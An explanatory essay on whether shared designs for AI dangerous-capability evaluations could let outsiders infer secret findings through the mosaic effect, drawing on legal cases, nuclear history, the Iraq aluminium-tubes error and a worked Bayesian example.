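# What shared AI evaluation designs can reveal about dangerous-capability findings

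## What is a mosaic effect, and which parts of an AI evaluation could feed one?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the control systems of a power grid. The companies that develop the most capable systems and government institutes in several countries run such tests. Some of them would like to share how they test but keep what they found secret. Whether they can do both depends on the mosaic effect, a term intelligence officers and lawyers use for revealing a secret by combining pieces of information that do not reveal it individually.

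In a hypothetical case, a government institute sends its counterpart in a rival country a twelve-page test plan with five groups of tasks. Three concern biology and require the AI system to help a trained biologist work out why a laboratory procedure failed. One concerns cyber operations, and one concerns autonomous behaviour, meaning what a system does when it acts for long stretches without human direction. None concerns chemistry. Each task would take an expert about two days. The institute has removed every score, and its officials believe they have shared only a method.

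An analyst on the receiving side reads the plan and asks why it includes so much biology and no chemistry, why it calls for a trained biologist rather than a beginner, and why it specifies two days. The institute may have already watched a system get through the easier tasks and now be worried about the harder ones, or it may just employ a lot of biologists. The plan alone may not show which explanation is right, but the analyst also has last year's version, a job advertisement and a minister's speech. Anyone in this position is an observer, meaning an outsider, such as a rival state or company, who tries to infer findings from a shared design.

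### The parts of an evaluation

A finding is anything an evaluator has learned about a system's dangerous capabilities from tests, incidents or intelligence. The evaluation design is everything about a test except its results. The institute in the example had to make six design decisions before it could run any tests.

The evaluation began with a threat model, which states who could cause harm, by what route, and where an AI system would help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point beyond which a particular actor can bring about a particular harm. The ladder is what the actor already has (expertise, money, materials, staff), and an AI system may add some of the missing rungs. On this account, an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens a real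 constraint on causing harm. For example, a system that explains uranium enrichment does not provide the centrifuges an actor would also need. A usable threat model therefore specifies an actor, an outcome and a bottleneck, and it should also state what it leaves out. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, assumes a non-expert adversary who uses ready-made prompt templates, and it explicitly excludes several other dangers, including AI agents that act on their own over long periods.

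The next part is the domain, the subject area that the evaluator tests. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the usual ones: cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research and development, and autonomy. Few evaluators have the staff to cover all of these equally well, so most choose among them.

Then somebody has to write tasks. In cyber operations this is fairly direct. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025)

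A draft framework for designing such tests gives an example in which the evaluator hands the system flawed code, and the system must use the flaw to reach a hidden piece of information and submit it to pass. Biology tests can't be this direct because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends safe proxy tasks instead, with evidence that they are predictive. As an example of a standard, it suggests that proxy scores should account for more than a quarter of the variation in scores on similar tasks (an out-of-sample R² above 0.25) before anyone extends the result to the dangerous task.

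The evaluator also calibrates difficulty, choosing a level at which scores are informative, since a test that every system fails is about as uninformative as one that every system passes. A test is saturated when systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. To delay saturation, an evaluator can build in headroom, the margin by which a test is deliberately harder than present systems can manage. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, mentions a small example. OpenAI took ProtocolQA, a published set of multiple-choice questions, and made the questions open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic.

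Elicitation is the prompting, tools or extra training that an evaluator uses to bring out the most a system can do. It matters because a low score may result from too little effort by the evaluator as easily as from a weak system. Sometimes very little effort makes a large difference. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) notes that simply telling language models to "think step by step" improved their performance on many tasks.

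The last design element is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or state has said it will act. Developers publish these thresholds in words. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI on "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create biological threats, and Anthropic on systems that "significantly help" individuals deploy weapons of mass destruction. An evaluator has to turn such a phrase into a number to test against it, and the number is often harder to find than the phrase. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern.

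The evaluator gets a result only at this stage. It may be a plain score or a comparison between people with and without the system. Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio U = HAI / H, where HAI is how well people perform with the AI system and H is how well they perform with ordinary tools such as web search. If 10 in 100 biologists solve a task with ordinary tools and 30 in 100 solve it with the system (invented numbers), U is 3. If nobody can solve it with ordinary tools, H is zero and U has no finite value. They treat this as a warning that the system has enabled people to do something they couldn't do without it.

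Evaluation results depend heavily on design, and a test of writing may produce quite different findings from a test of laboratory work. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, which found that AI help had no significant effect on completing multistage work.

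People usually call everything from the threat model to the threshold "method", and call the result and the evaluator's conclusions "findings". The reporting checklist of McCaslin and colleagues is divided in roughly this way. Its first half covers threat relevance, test construction and elicitation, and its second half covers the system's performance, the human baseline and the interpretation. But the halves overlap, because an item in the first calls for a sample question and the system's response, and that response is already a small result. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which sorts the non-public information that developers could give to outside testers, puts internal evaluation processes and their results in a single group.

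### One piece or many

In its open-data guidance, *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (Young, 2025), the White House budget office defined the mosaic effect as the risk that a set of data will compromise a protected interest, such as privacy or national security, when someone combines it with other available information. Before releasing anything potentially sensitive, agencies had to consider other public data "in any medium and from any source", which is difficult because no agency knows everything that is already public. The aggregation hazard is the risk of harm that a mosaic effect creates for whoever releases the pieces. NIST, the US standards agency, notes in its glossary entry on *data aggregation* that combined data may deserve a higher classification or "benefit an adversary".

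A leak is a mosaic effect only if several pieces of information together reveal what none of them reveals alone. If the institute's plan contained the line "repeat the July test in which the system solved the procedure unaided", that line would give the finding away by itself. This is plain inference at most, and an editor could fix the problem by deleting the line. But the three groups of biology tasks, the two days, the missing chemistry and the job advertisement might together point to a finding that none of them supports alone, which leaves the editor no single line to delete. An official who reviews documents one at a time can therefore correctly judge each one harmless and still release the secret.

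Specialists in database security drew a similar but not identical distinction in the 1990s. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, in *NCSC Technical Report*, a study for the US National Computer Security Center, use "inference" for the deduction of protected information from visible data, however many items it takes, and "aggregation" for a collection that deserves more protection than any of its members. For example, the names of companies and government agencies may be public, while the fact that a certain company works for a certain agency is secret. Such a fact can leak through what the data mean, without anyone breaking into a system.

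Two more points from Ashby and colleagues apply to evaluations. First, their list of materials for inference includes not only stored values but also the absence of data, data that disappear or change over time, and common knowledge. Second, their list of kinds of inference includes a probabilistic one, in which the user has no proof but becomes more confident than the data's owner can accept. The usual measure for this is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. An observer who holds several pieces of evidence with modest likelihood ratios may end up fairly confident, provided the pieces do not all have the same innocent explanation.

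The idea is also easy to overuse. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) calls it uncontroversial, as a statement of fact, that seemingly insignificant information can become significant in combination. He objects that people usually offer it as an argument in legal disputes over secrecy and national security. Somebody might combine almost any document with something else, so a claim that particular pieces disclose a particular secret needs its own evidence.

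### Three leaks that people confuse

When officials worry about sharing an evaluation, they may have any of three dangers in mind.

One danger is that a test's content teaches a harmful skill. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that datasets for testing dangerous capabilities are dual use, because other actors could train their own models on them. McCaslin and colleagues raise a similar concern about published details that help malicious users. They advise developers to leave such details out of the report, show them to an independent third party, and include that party's statement.

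Elicitation methods could also strengthen a rival's system. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International*, a paper on cooperation between government AI safety institutes, points out that methods for bringing out dangerous capabilities in a test could also bring them out in an attack. Bucknall and colleagues add that a good quantitative test gives anyone who wants to build a dangerous system a measure to guide their work. The Singapore document describes some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities as potentially sensitive to share.

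The remaining danger, and the one examined here, is that an observer could infer what the evaluator has seen from the choices in the design. It can exist without the others. Suppose the institute deleted every question and prompt from its twelve pages, leaving only the headings, the threat model and the two-day estimate. Nobody could train a model on headings or learn an elicitation trick from them, but the analyst could still ask all the same questions about the design. Conversely, a large bank of questions copied from a public textbook might teach a model a good deal while revealing nothing about the institute's findings.

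The literature on sharing is mostly about content and elicitation. Bucknall and colleagues worry that joint evaluations could expose sensitive information, specifically the specialist knowledge a partner would have to hand over to test, for instance, offensive cyber skills. Thurnherr sorts information by how safely the British and American institutes could share it. Detailed evaluation methods are a "Gray Area". Pre-release results are "High Trust" if the institutes would share them before the system's release. Evaluation standards, including which models to test and how, are "No Brainers" to share by default.

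If design choices can expose findings, that last category is less safe than it looks, at least where a standard closely follows its author's recent findings. If the effect is weak, her categories can stay as they are. Nobody appears to have measured the effect for AI evaluations, so for now the argument relies on reasoning and analogy with other fields.

### Who shares, and what they would rather keep

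Developers share information about their evaluations with the public through the reports that accompany new systems, and with outside testers and government institutes under closer terms. They have commercial secrets to protect, and a detailed account of a system's abilities is useful to competitors. *Expanding External Access* predicts that a company that puts information security first will describe its internal evaluations only at a high level. Developers also have a less selfish reason to withhold detail. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that exchanging results could lead competing developers to behave less responsibly, and suggests reporting only when a system passes certain thresholds, which could be high enough to avoid giving away detail.

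Members of the international network of government institutes that Thurnherr describes agreed to exchange research findings and the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves much open. In her view, sharing reduces duplicated work, builds trust, and lowers the risk that companies move to wherever the rules are weakest. But an institute that tests a company's unreleased system holds the company's secrets as well as its own, and where the law does not compel disclosure, a company that feels exposed can stop cooperating. Thurnherr also notes that leaked results might guide competitors or malicious actors towards lines of research they would not have thought promising. Someone who infers the same result from a test plan gets the same guidance, but with less certainty.

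The stakes are higher between rival states, which are also less used to sharing. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals would find it harder to cooperate on evaluations than on verification or common protocols, though they do not advise against trying. Rivals have reason to try because many of the harms would cross borders, and because each side can better interpret the other's safety claims if it knows how the other tests. The United States and China held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed on a new one in 2026.

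A state in that position may want to hide a reassuring finding as much as an alarming one. An alarming finding shows a rival what has become possible, while a reassuring one may show where the state's own systems are weak or which dangers it has stopped watching for.

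## Has combining harmless pieces revealed secrets before?

Combining harmless pieces has revealed secrets in a few well-documented cases, though fewer than American secrecy law would suggest. US judges accepted the mosaic idea in the 1970s largely on the word of the officials who wanted to keep the secrets. The better evidence comes from outside the courts, mostly from nuclear physics. In another case, intelligence analysts assembled a mosaic over more than a year and got it wrong.

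### How American judges came to accept the idea

Victor Marchetti worked for the CIA from 1955 to 1969, became executive assistant to its deputy director, and then began to write about the agency. He had signed a secrecy agreement, and the government sued to make him submit his manuscripts to the CIA before publication. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the government but required the CIA to respond within thirty days and allowed it to block only classified information that was not already public.

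Chief Judge Haynsworth also explained why judges should not review whether the information deserved to be classified. He wrote that the importance of one item may depend on knowledge of many others, so something that seems trivial to an outsider can matter a great deal to a person with "a broad view of the scene". He thought judges could never learn enough about foreign intelligence to have that view.

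Later courts quote this passage as the root of the mosaic doctrine, but Haynsworth was arguing about who should decide what stays secret. His opinion does not identify any secret that a reader could have assembled from Marchetti's details. Judge Craven agreed with the result but rejected this part of the reasoning. He would presume a classification reasonable unless the challenger proved otherwise, but he would not accept a rule that judges could never review one. Later events gave him some support. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on Marchetti's later book, *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, the government first demanded 339 deletions, then reduced that to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers.

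The D.C. Circuit used the image of the mosaic in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and groups who had opposed the Vietnam War claimed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had collected their international messages without warrants. They wanted the agency to admit or deny it and argued that a bare yes or no would not expose any method, an argument the judges called naive.

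An invented example illustrates the judges' reasoning. Suppose a foreign embassy had sent a cable to one plaintiff through London and another to a second plaintiff through Paris. If the NSA admitted holding the London cable and denied holding the Paris one, the embassy would learn something about which route was safe. Neither answer would reveal much alone, and the embassy could draw the conclusion only because it knew how it had sent each cable. The court wrote that intelligence work had become more like building a mosaic than a "cloak and dagger affair". It required only a reasonable danger of exposure and gave the government's claim the "utmost deference", but it did explain how the disclosure could expose the secret.

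*CIA v. Sims* (1985) is the closest parallel to the problem of evaluation designs. The case arose under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The requesters wanted the names of the researchers and institutions behind MKULTRA, a Cold War CIA programme on brainwashing and interrogation. The U.S. Supreme Court let the agency withhold both. The justices reasoned that someone who already knew about the project could often identify the researcher from the name of the university.

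The justices then went beyond names and held that the subjects an agency investigates can also inform an adversary. As an example, they imagined the CIA subscribing to an obscure but publicly available Eastern European technical journal. A foreign government that learned of the subscription would know that the agency found something useful in the journal, and could spoil it as a source. An observer who reads a list of test domains is in much the same position, because the list reveals which publicly known subjects the evaluators chose.

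In all three opinions, the judges found it plausible that combining harmless pieces can reveal secrets, but the opinions contain little evidence of how often this happens. In *Sims*, the justices relied on the CIA's account of the risk and let the agency keep withholding some institutions' names after it had released many others.

### The compilation rule and its critics

Officials who classify documents use a stricter version of the idea. Section 1.7(e) of the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets them classify a compilation of unclassified items if the items together reveal an association or relationship that the individual items do not. That association or relationship must also meet the standards for classification, so an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosing it would do.

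To classify the institute's twelve-page test plan under this rule, an official would therefore have to name the hidden relationship it reveals, for instance that an unreleased system had already passed the easier biology tasks. A suspicion that so many headings might together reveal something would not be enough. The order prohibits classification where there is significant doubt.

The order also applies only to information that the US government owns, controls or has had someone produce for it, so it would not cover a test plan that a company wrote for itself. Which test plans it covers may change as governments do more of the testing. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that a June 2026 executive order told several agencies, including the NSA, to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models.

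Some classification specialists think the compilation rule is a mistake. Arvin Quist, who worked on classification at Oak Ridge, argued this in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1992). He starts from what the US Department of Energy's classifiers call the keystone principle, under which nobody may divide a secret into pieces that are all unclassified. If a set of unclassified pieces reveals a secret, then somebody misjudged at least one of them. Classifying the set as secret achieves nothing, because an adversary can collect the same pieces.

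Quist supports this by arguing that an unclassified item does zero damage by definition, and any number of zeros adds up to zero. The argument is weak because damage need not add up that way. Either half of a safe's combination is useless to a thief on its own, but the two together open the safe. This objection doesn't undermine his practical advice, though. He tells classifiers to assume that every recipient is an expert in the field who has read everything already released, and to protect whichever piece the inference depends on.

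He also shows how hard it is to say when a collection of unclassified facts becomes classified. He discusses a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. Nobody could say whether a list of 23 locations, or of 499, would be classified.

The court cases that Quist collects include several about lists of studies, which resemble lists of tests. In one from 1978, a requester asked for the titles of the study and decision memoranda that the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, had issued since January 1969. The council refused to release even the unclassified titles. Its staff secretary argued that the titles, read together, would show a foreign analyst which issues worried the government and how it reacted to world events. The judge agreed, but left the requester free to ask again for the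 unclassified titles in scrambled order. Quist concludes that the sequence and dates were the sensitive part. If so, whether the list was safe to release could have depended on how it was sorted.

Other judges reached different conclusions about similar material. In 1976 a court ordered the Defense Department to release the unclassified titles in its indexes of research reports, although officials believed the full set revealed the direction of military research. In 1987 an appeals court accepted the same argument for the bulletins themselves, but sent the case back, asking whether many of the entries had already appeared in a catalogue held by public libraries.

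The Army found a simpler solution in a case that ended in 1982. A reporter had asked for readiness ratings for all 168 of its major combat units, and an Army regulation made any single unit's rating unclassified. The trial judge pointed out that 168 people could each request one unit's rating. The Army changed the regulation so that even a single rating was confidential, and then won on appeal. This was Quist's remedy, and it meant the public could no longer get the individual ratings either.

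### When the inference worked

The best-known success came from noticing that papers were missing. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. In early 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, went to the university library there to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response and almost nothing else about nuclear fission in the American and British journals, and the leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing on it too. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that this silence was a sign of vigorous secret work, and urged him to start a Soviet bomb project. David Holloway tells the story in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

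No single gap in publication would have justified a letter, because journals have thin issues and physicists change subjects. But nearly a hundred papers on fission had appeared in 1939, and the silence covered the whole field at once. An absence is evidence only if the observer had good reason to expect something, and Flyorov did because he had worked in the field.

He was right, although the missing papers could also have been explained by the war drawing many physicists into radar. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission, and the US government confirmed the existence of its bomb programme in August 1945. It is harder to establish how much his letter mattered. Soviet spies had been reporting on the British bomb effort since the autumn of 1941, so Moscow did not depend on his letter.

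The Nth Country Experiment was closer to a planned test. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, wanted to know whether a country without access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon. It gave the job to physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons work. One left early, and David Dobson and Robert Selden did most of the remaining work. They could use only unclassified literature. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's experts replied with the result it would have given. After about three person-years they had a complete design, which the laboratory's assessors judged credible. Dobson and Selden later learned that it would very probably have worked.

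The experiment shows that capable newcomers can rebuild closely guarded knowledge from public material, but it is a less exact parallel for an observer reading a test plan. The laboratory's replies spared the physicists the expensive trials that a real country would have had to run. The physicists were also solving a problem in physics, which has the same answer for everyone who works on it. What an institute saw its AI system do last July is a historical fact, which an observer can't derive from first principles and has to infer from traces.

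In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist and former Air Force pilot, did something similar in public. He set out to write an article for *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He read unclassified books and articles, toured weapons plants, and asked officials and scientists questions, noting which ones they avoided. The government sued to stop publication. Its lawyers argued that it could censor even public-domain material if a writer had combined it in a way that would do grave harm. This is close to the purest form of the mosaic theory.

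Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in March. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

The lawsuit also showed the world that Morland was roughly right. Until then he was an amateur with a theory, and he had made mistakes, some of which he later corrected in print. By going to court, the government signaled to every foreign weapons designer that the article was worth reading. The justices in *Sims* made the same point six years later, when they acknowledged that even explaining why information must stay secret could help a foreign intelligence service.

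Morland's interviews weaken the case as an example of combining harmless pieces, because a weapons scientist's refusal to answer a question can reveal more than a library book. The defence also found that a report with sensitive details had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library by mistake. It is hard to tell how much Morland could have worked out from harmless public information alone.

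### When a stated fear directs attention

People sometimes cite an al-Qaeda memo as another example. In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought two computers in Kabul that looters had taken from an al-Qaeda office. He published some of their contents in *The Atlantic* in 2004 as *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive*. In a memo from April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, recommended a chemical and biological weapons programme. He told a colleague that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy such weapons were to make.

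Talking about danger did real harm here, but al-Zawahiri did not infer a secret. American officials had voiced their fears openly, and he believed them. He would have learned where to look even if the officials had known nothing beyond what they said in public. Deleting a telltale detail from one of their speeches would have made no difference, because the subject of the speech was enough to alert him.

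The distinction affects what an evaluator should worry about. A published list of test domains could direct a reader's attention in this way even if the evaluator had drawn it up at random and had no findings to hide. A rival government that has worried about biological weapons for decades would learn nothing from the subject heading, but might learn a good deal from a change in the kind of biology tested. The CIA faced both problems with its MKULTRA programme. Its director, Stansfield Turner, said in an affidavit quoted by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Sims* that the agency had hidden its part in the programme to avoid stimulating hostile countries' interest in the same research. The justices were more concerned that those countries might infer the project's nature and scope.

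### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and they had a shipment seized in Jordan. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. They noted that international rules restricted the alloy because of its nuclear uses, and that Iraq had asked for unusually precise dimensions, paid a high price and tried to hide the purchases. Iraq was also shopping for magnets and machine tools that a centrifuge plant would need. In October 2002 most of the agencies put these pieces together in a joint estimate and judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

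The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in July 2004 that the information the agencies already had indicated the aluminium tubes were for conventional rockets, not a nuclear programme. Iraq had been making artillery rockets from the same kind of tube for years. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported later in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that it had found no concerted effort to restart it. In March 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reached the same view of the tubes and sharply criticised the analysis.

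The analysts had many pieces, most of them accurate, but a rocket programme would have produced nearly all of them too. UN sanctions barred Iraq from buying the tubes for either purpose, so it had to hide the purchases either way. Engineers copying an existing rocket might ask for needless precision because they were nervous about changing anything. The magnets and machine tools had ordinary industrial uses. Five clues that fit both explanations do little to help an analyst choose between them, and counting them as five separate confirmations makes the analyst far too sure.

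Some experts saw this at the time. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy argued that the tubes were a poor fit for enrichment and a good fit for rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. But the Army's specialists in ground weapons, who should have recognised a rocket part, wrongly advised that the tubes were an unlikely choice for one. Silberman and Robb also found that analysts working on Iraq's weapons more generally had started from the belief that Iraq was hiding programmes, and came to demand proof that it was not.

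An analyst who reads a rival's test plan could easily make the same error. If the institute employs a lot of biologists, that alone could explain the job advertisement, the minister's speech and the choice of tasks. An analyst who counts these as separate signs of an alarming discovery may become confident in a false belief about what the evaluator has found. This can also do harm, because the analyst's government may act on that belief, and the evaluator could correct it only by revealing the finding.

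### Pozen's criticism, and a reply

The leading criticism of the doctrine is David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, which he wrote as a law student and the Yale Law Journal published in December 2005. Pozen accepts that the theory is essentially valid as a description of how intelligence works, but he objects to how agencies use it in court. The theory had attracted little notice for years. Agencies began to press it more aggressively after the attacks of September 2001, and in his view they applied it in ways nobody could refute.

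An agency that withholds a document on mosaic grounds claims that an unspecified adversary could combine it with other information to work out something sensitive. The requester doesn't know what the other information is, and the agency won't say because that would help the adversary. The court in *Marchetti* wrote that judges lack the background to form a view. The claim also stays speculative, because if the document remains secret, nobody finds out whether releasing it would have done any harm. Pozen concluded, against the precedents, that judges should examine mosaic claims more closely.

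The best defense of the agencies is that a claim may be true even if a judge can't test it, and other people can test it outside court. Someone could collect the pieces an agency proposes to release, give them to capable outsiders who don't know the secret, and see what they conclude. Livermore did roughly this in the 1960s, and the FBI appears to have tried it too. The opinion in *Ryan Noah Shapiro, Appellant v. United States Department of Justice, Appellee* (2019) describes a 1982 article in which William Webster, then the bureau's director, reported a test called Operation Mosaic. He described how innocuous-looking records from different FOIA releases, or a release and a requester's own knowledge, could be combined to expose sensitive matters such as the bureau's sources.

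That would be valuable evidence if outsiders could examine it, but they have had trouble doing so. Ryan Shapiro sued for the FBI's records on mosaic theory and its possible uses in handling FOIA requests. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2019 that the bureau had not adequately explained its search. The FBI identified each of the numbered files as either irrelevant to the request or destroyed, but among other gaps, it did not clearly account for the files whose numbers it had redacted. Outsiders therefore have to rely on a summary of the one known test of the theory on ordinary government records, given by the head of the agency that ran it at a time when the agency had its own requests to resist.

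The reply answers the objection that the theory can't be tested, but it doesn't support any particular untested claim, and most claims are untested. A government institute that refuses to share an evaluation design on mosaic grounds should be able to meet the demands of section 1.7(e), at least in private, by naming the finding at risk, listing the pieces, and explaining how an observer would infer the finding from them.

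### Why the successes are hard to count

The successful observers had expertise and a definite question before they found the answer. Flyorov knew what a normal year of fission papers looked like, and Dobson and Selden were trained physicists. Morland had no such training, but he spent months learning enough to ask specialists good questions. None of them simply collected documents and waited for a pattern to appear. The analysts who misread the tubes also had expertise and a definite question, so these advantages are evidently not enough. They lacked a piece of evidence that a nuclear programme would have produced and a rocket programme would not. Probability provides a way to judge how strong such evidence is and to combine several pieces of it.

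These cases can't show how often an attempt succeeds. Historians remember Flyorov because he was right. Other scientists in other libraries must have read great meaning into a gap in the journals and been wrong, and nobody keeps their letters in a museum. If observers have made four serious attempts of this kind and three worked, officials should be very cautious about what they release. If they have made four hundred and three worked, most of the caution is wasted. (Both totals are inventions, and nobody knows the true one.)

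Secrecy distorts the record in the other direction too. An intelligence service that works out a rival's secret from published scraps has every reason to keep quiet, so some of the best successes may never become public. The tubes became a famous failure because a war followed and two official inquiries went through the files, while smaller errors stay in the archives. The Nth Country Experiment is only one trial, but it is least affected by this problem, because the laboratory chose the question and the participants before anyone knew the answer and would have recorded a failure as readily as a success.

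## How does a choice of test become evidence about a finding?

A test plan is evidence about a finding if evaluators who have the finding are more likely to write that plan than evaluators who don't. There is usually some difference, because good tests are expensive. An institute that can afford five groups of tasks will spend the money where it expects to learn something, and its expectations depend partly on what it has already seen. An observer can try to infer those expectations from the tests, and the finding from the expectations.

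### Why tests tend to follow findings

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how an evaluator should spend a limited testing budget. It puts all dangers on a single scale of severity, and each test detects danger at one part of that scale. An evaluator who could forecast exactly how dangerous the next system would be should put all its tests at that level and just below. Real evaluators can't, so they have to spread their tests over the levels that seem plausible given their earlier estimates. The paper is about catching danger early and does not discuss information leaks. But if earlier estimates determine where the tests go, the position of the tests carries some information about those estimates.

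A choice of test reveals more about a finding when the evaluator follows its estimates closely. Under the model, it is better to split the budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers, because an evaluator who tests only near the estimate falls further behind over time. With a split budget, however, the choice of tests reveals less about the findings.

Testers can also expect a capability before anyone has found it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that details of a system's training data help outside testers guess which dangerous capabilities it may have learned. A tester who saw a lot of virology in the data might add virology tasks before anyone had tried the system on one. An observer who inferred from those tasks that the system was good at virology would be mistaking the tester's guess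 for a result.

Economists have modeled this inference formally. In *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024), a sender with private information publicly chooses an experiment, and a receiver updates their beliefs on seeing the choice, before seeing the outcome. The experiment's cost depends on what the sender already believes, so senders who know different things may choose differently. If every sender would choose the same experiment whatever they knew, the receiver would learn nothing from the choice. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) includes the same updating step in a model with several senders. That step also applies to evaluators, but the models' predictions about which experiment gets chosen do not, because these senders want to change the receiver's mind, whereas an evaluator mostly wants to find something out.

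*Private Sequential Learning* (Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu, 2018) contains the closest formal match. In one example, a firm wants to find the best price for a new product before launch. It surveys customers at one test price after another and learns each time whether the best price is higher or lower. A competitor can see the test prices but not the answers. Suppose the firm tests $50, then $75, then $62.50 (invented prices). The competitor now knows that the first answer was "higher" and the second was "lower", because otherwise the firm would have tested different prices.

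Halving the range like this is the fastest way to search, but the questions reveal nearly everything about the answer. To narrow the price down to about a thousandth of the range (1/1,024), the firm needs 10 surveys. If it instead asked about 1,024 evenly spaced prices fixed in advance, its questions would reveal nothing about the answers. Tsitsiklis and colleagues show that the firm can limit what the competitor learns with far fewer surveys. To find the price with precision ε while giving the competitor at most a 1 in L chance of a good guess, the firm needs no more than log₂(1/Lε) + 2L surveys. At the same precision, with L set at 8, that is 23 surveys, and the competitor has at most a one-in-eight chance of getting within a sixteenth of the range. *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (2019) extends the model to noisy answers, which is closer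 to AI testing, where a system may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

Like the firm that halves the range, an institute that writes each year's tests in response to last year's results can reveal something about those results through its choice of tests. If it fixed five years of tests in advance, the later plans would reveal nothing about the earlier results, but many of the tests would be useless. The model is a worst case, though, because the competitor sees every question and knows the firm's strategy. Someone reading a test plan sees only a few of the choices and has to guess the reasons for them, so they need a way to handle weak evidence.

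### Working out the odds

Bayes' rule does this, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The analyst with the twelve-page test plan wonders whether the institute has already seen a system complete the easier biology tasks unaided. Before opening the plan, the analyst puts the chance at 10%. All the numbers in this example are invented. Three choices in the plan seem relevant.

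| Design choice | Chance of it with the finding | Chance of it without the finding | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the finding, given this choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most task groups concern biology | 60% | 30% | 2 | 18% |
| Tasks assume a trained biologist | 45% | 15% | 3 | 25% |
| Each task takes an expert two days | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 22% |

For the first row, multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 2 gives odds of 2 to 9, which is 2 chances in 11, or about 18%. None of the choices raises the analyst's estimate above 25%.

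If the choices are independent, the analyst can multiply the three ratios to get 2 × 3 × 2.5 = 15. The odds become 15 to 9, which is a probability of 62.5%. Through this mosaic effect, the finding has gone from unlikely to more likely than not.

The answer also depends heavily on the starting probability. With the same three clues, an analyst who began at 1% would reach only about 13%, and one who began at 50% would reach about 94%. Analysts can't get the starting probability from the plan, so two competent analysts can read the same twelve pages and disagree.

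### When the choices share a cause

Multiplying is valid only if the choices are independent both among institutes that have the finding and among those that don't. Within each group, institutes that made one choice must be no more or less likely than the rest to have made the others. Real test plans will often break this condition.

Suppose some countries have a law that requires all three features. If an institute has the finding, its country passes the law 45% of the time, perhaps because officials have briefed the legislature. If it doesn't, the country still passes the law 15% of the time, out of general worry. No institute writes tasks for a trained biologist unless the law requires it. Whether or not it has the finding, an institute without the law concentrates on biology for its own reasons in a further 15% of cases, and chooses two-day tasks in a further 5%.

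These assumptions reproduce every percentage in the table. For example, a design in which most task groups concern biology appears in 45% + 15% = 60% of cases with the finding and 15% + 15% = 30% of cases without it. The other rows work the same way. But all three features now appear together only where the law exists, which is in 45% of cases with the finding and 15% of cases without it. The joint likelihood ratio is therefore 45% / 15% = 3, so the odds of the finding are 3 to 9 and its probability is 25%.

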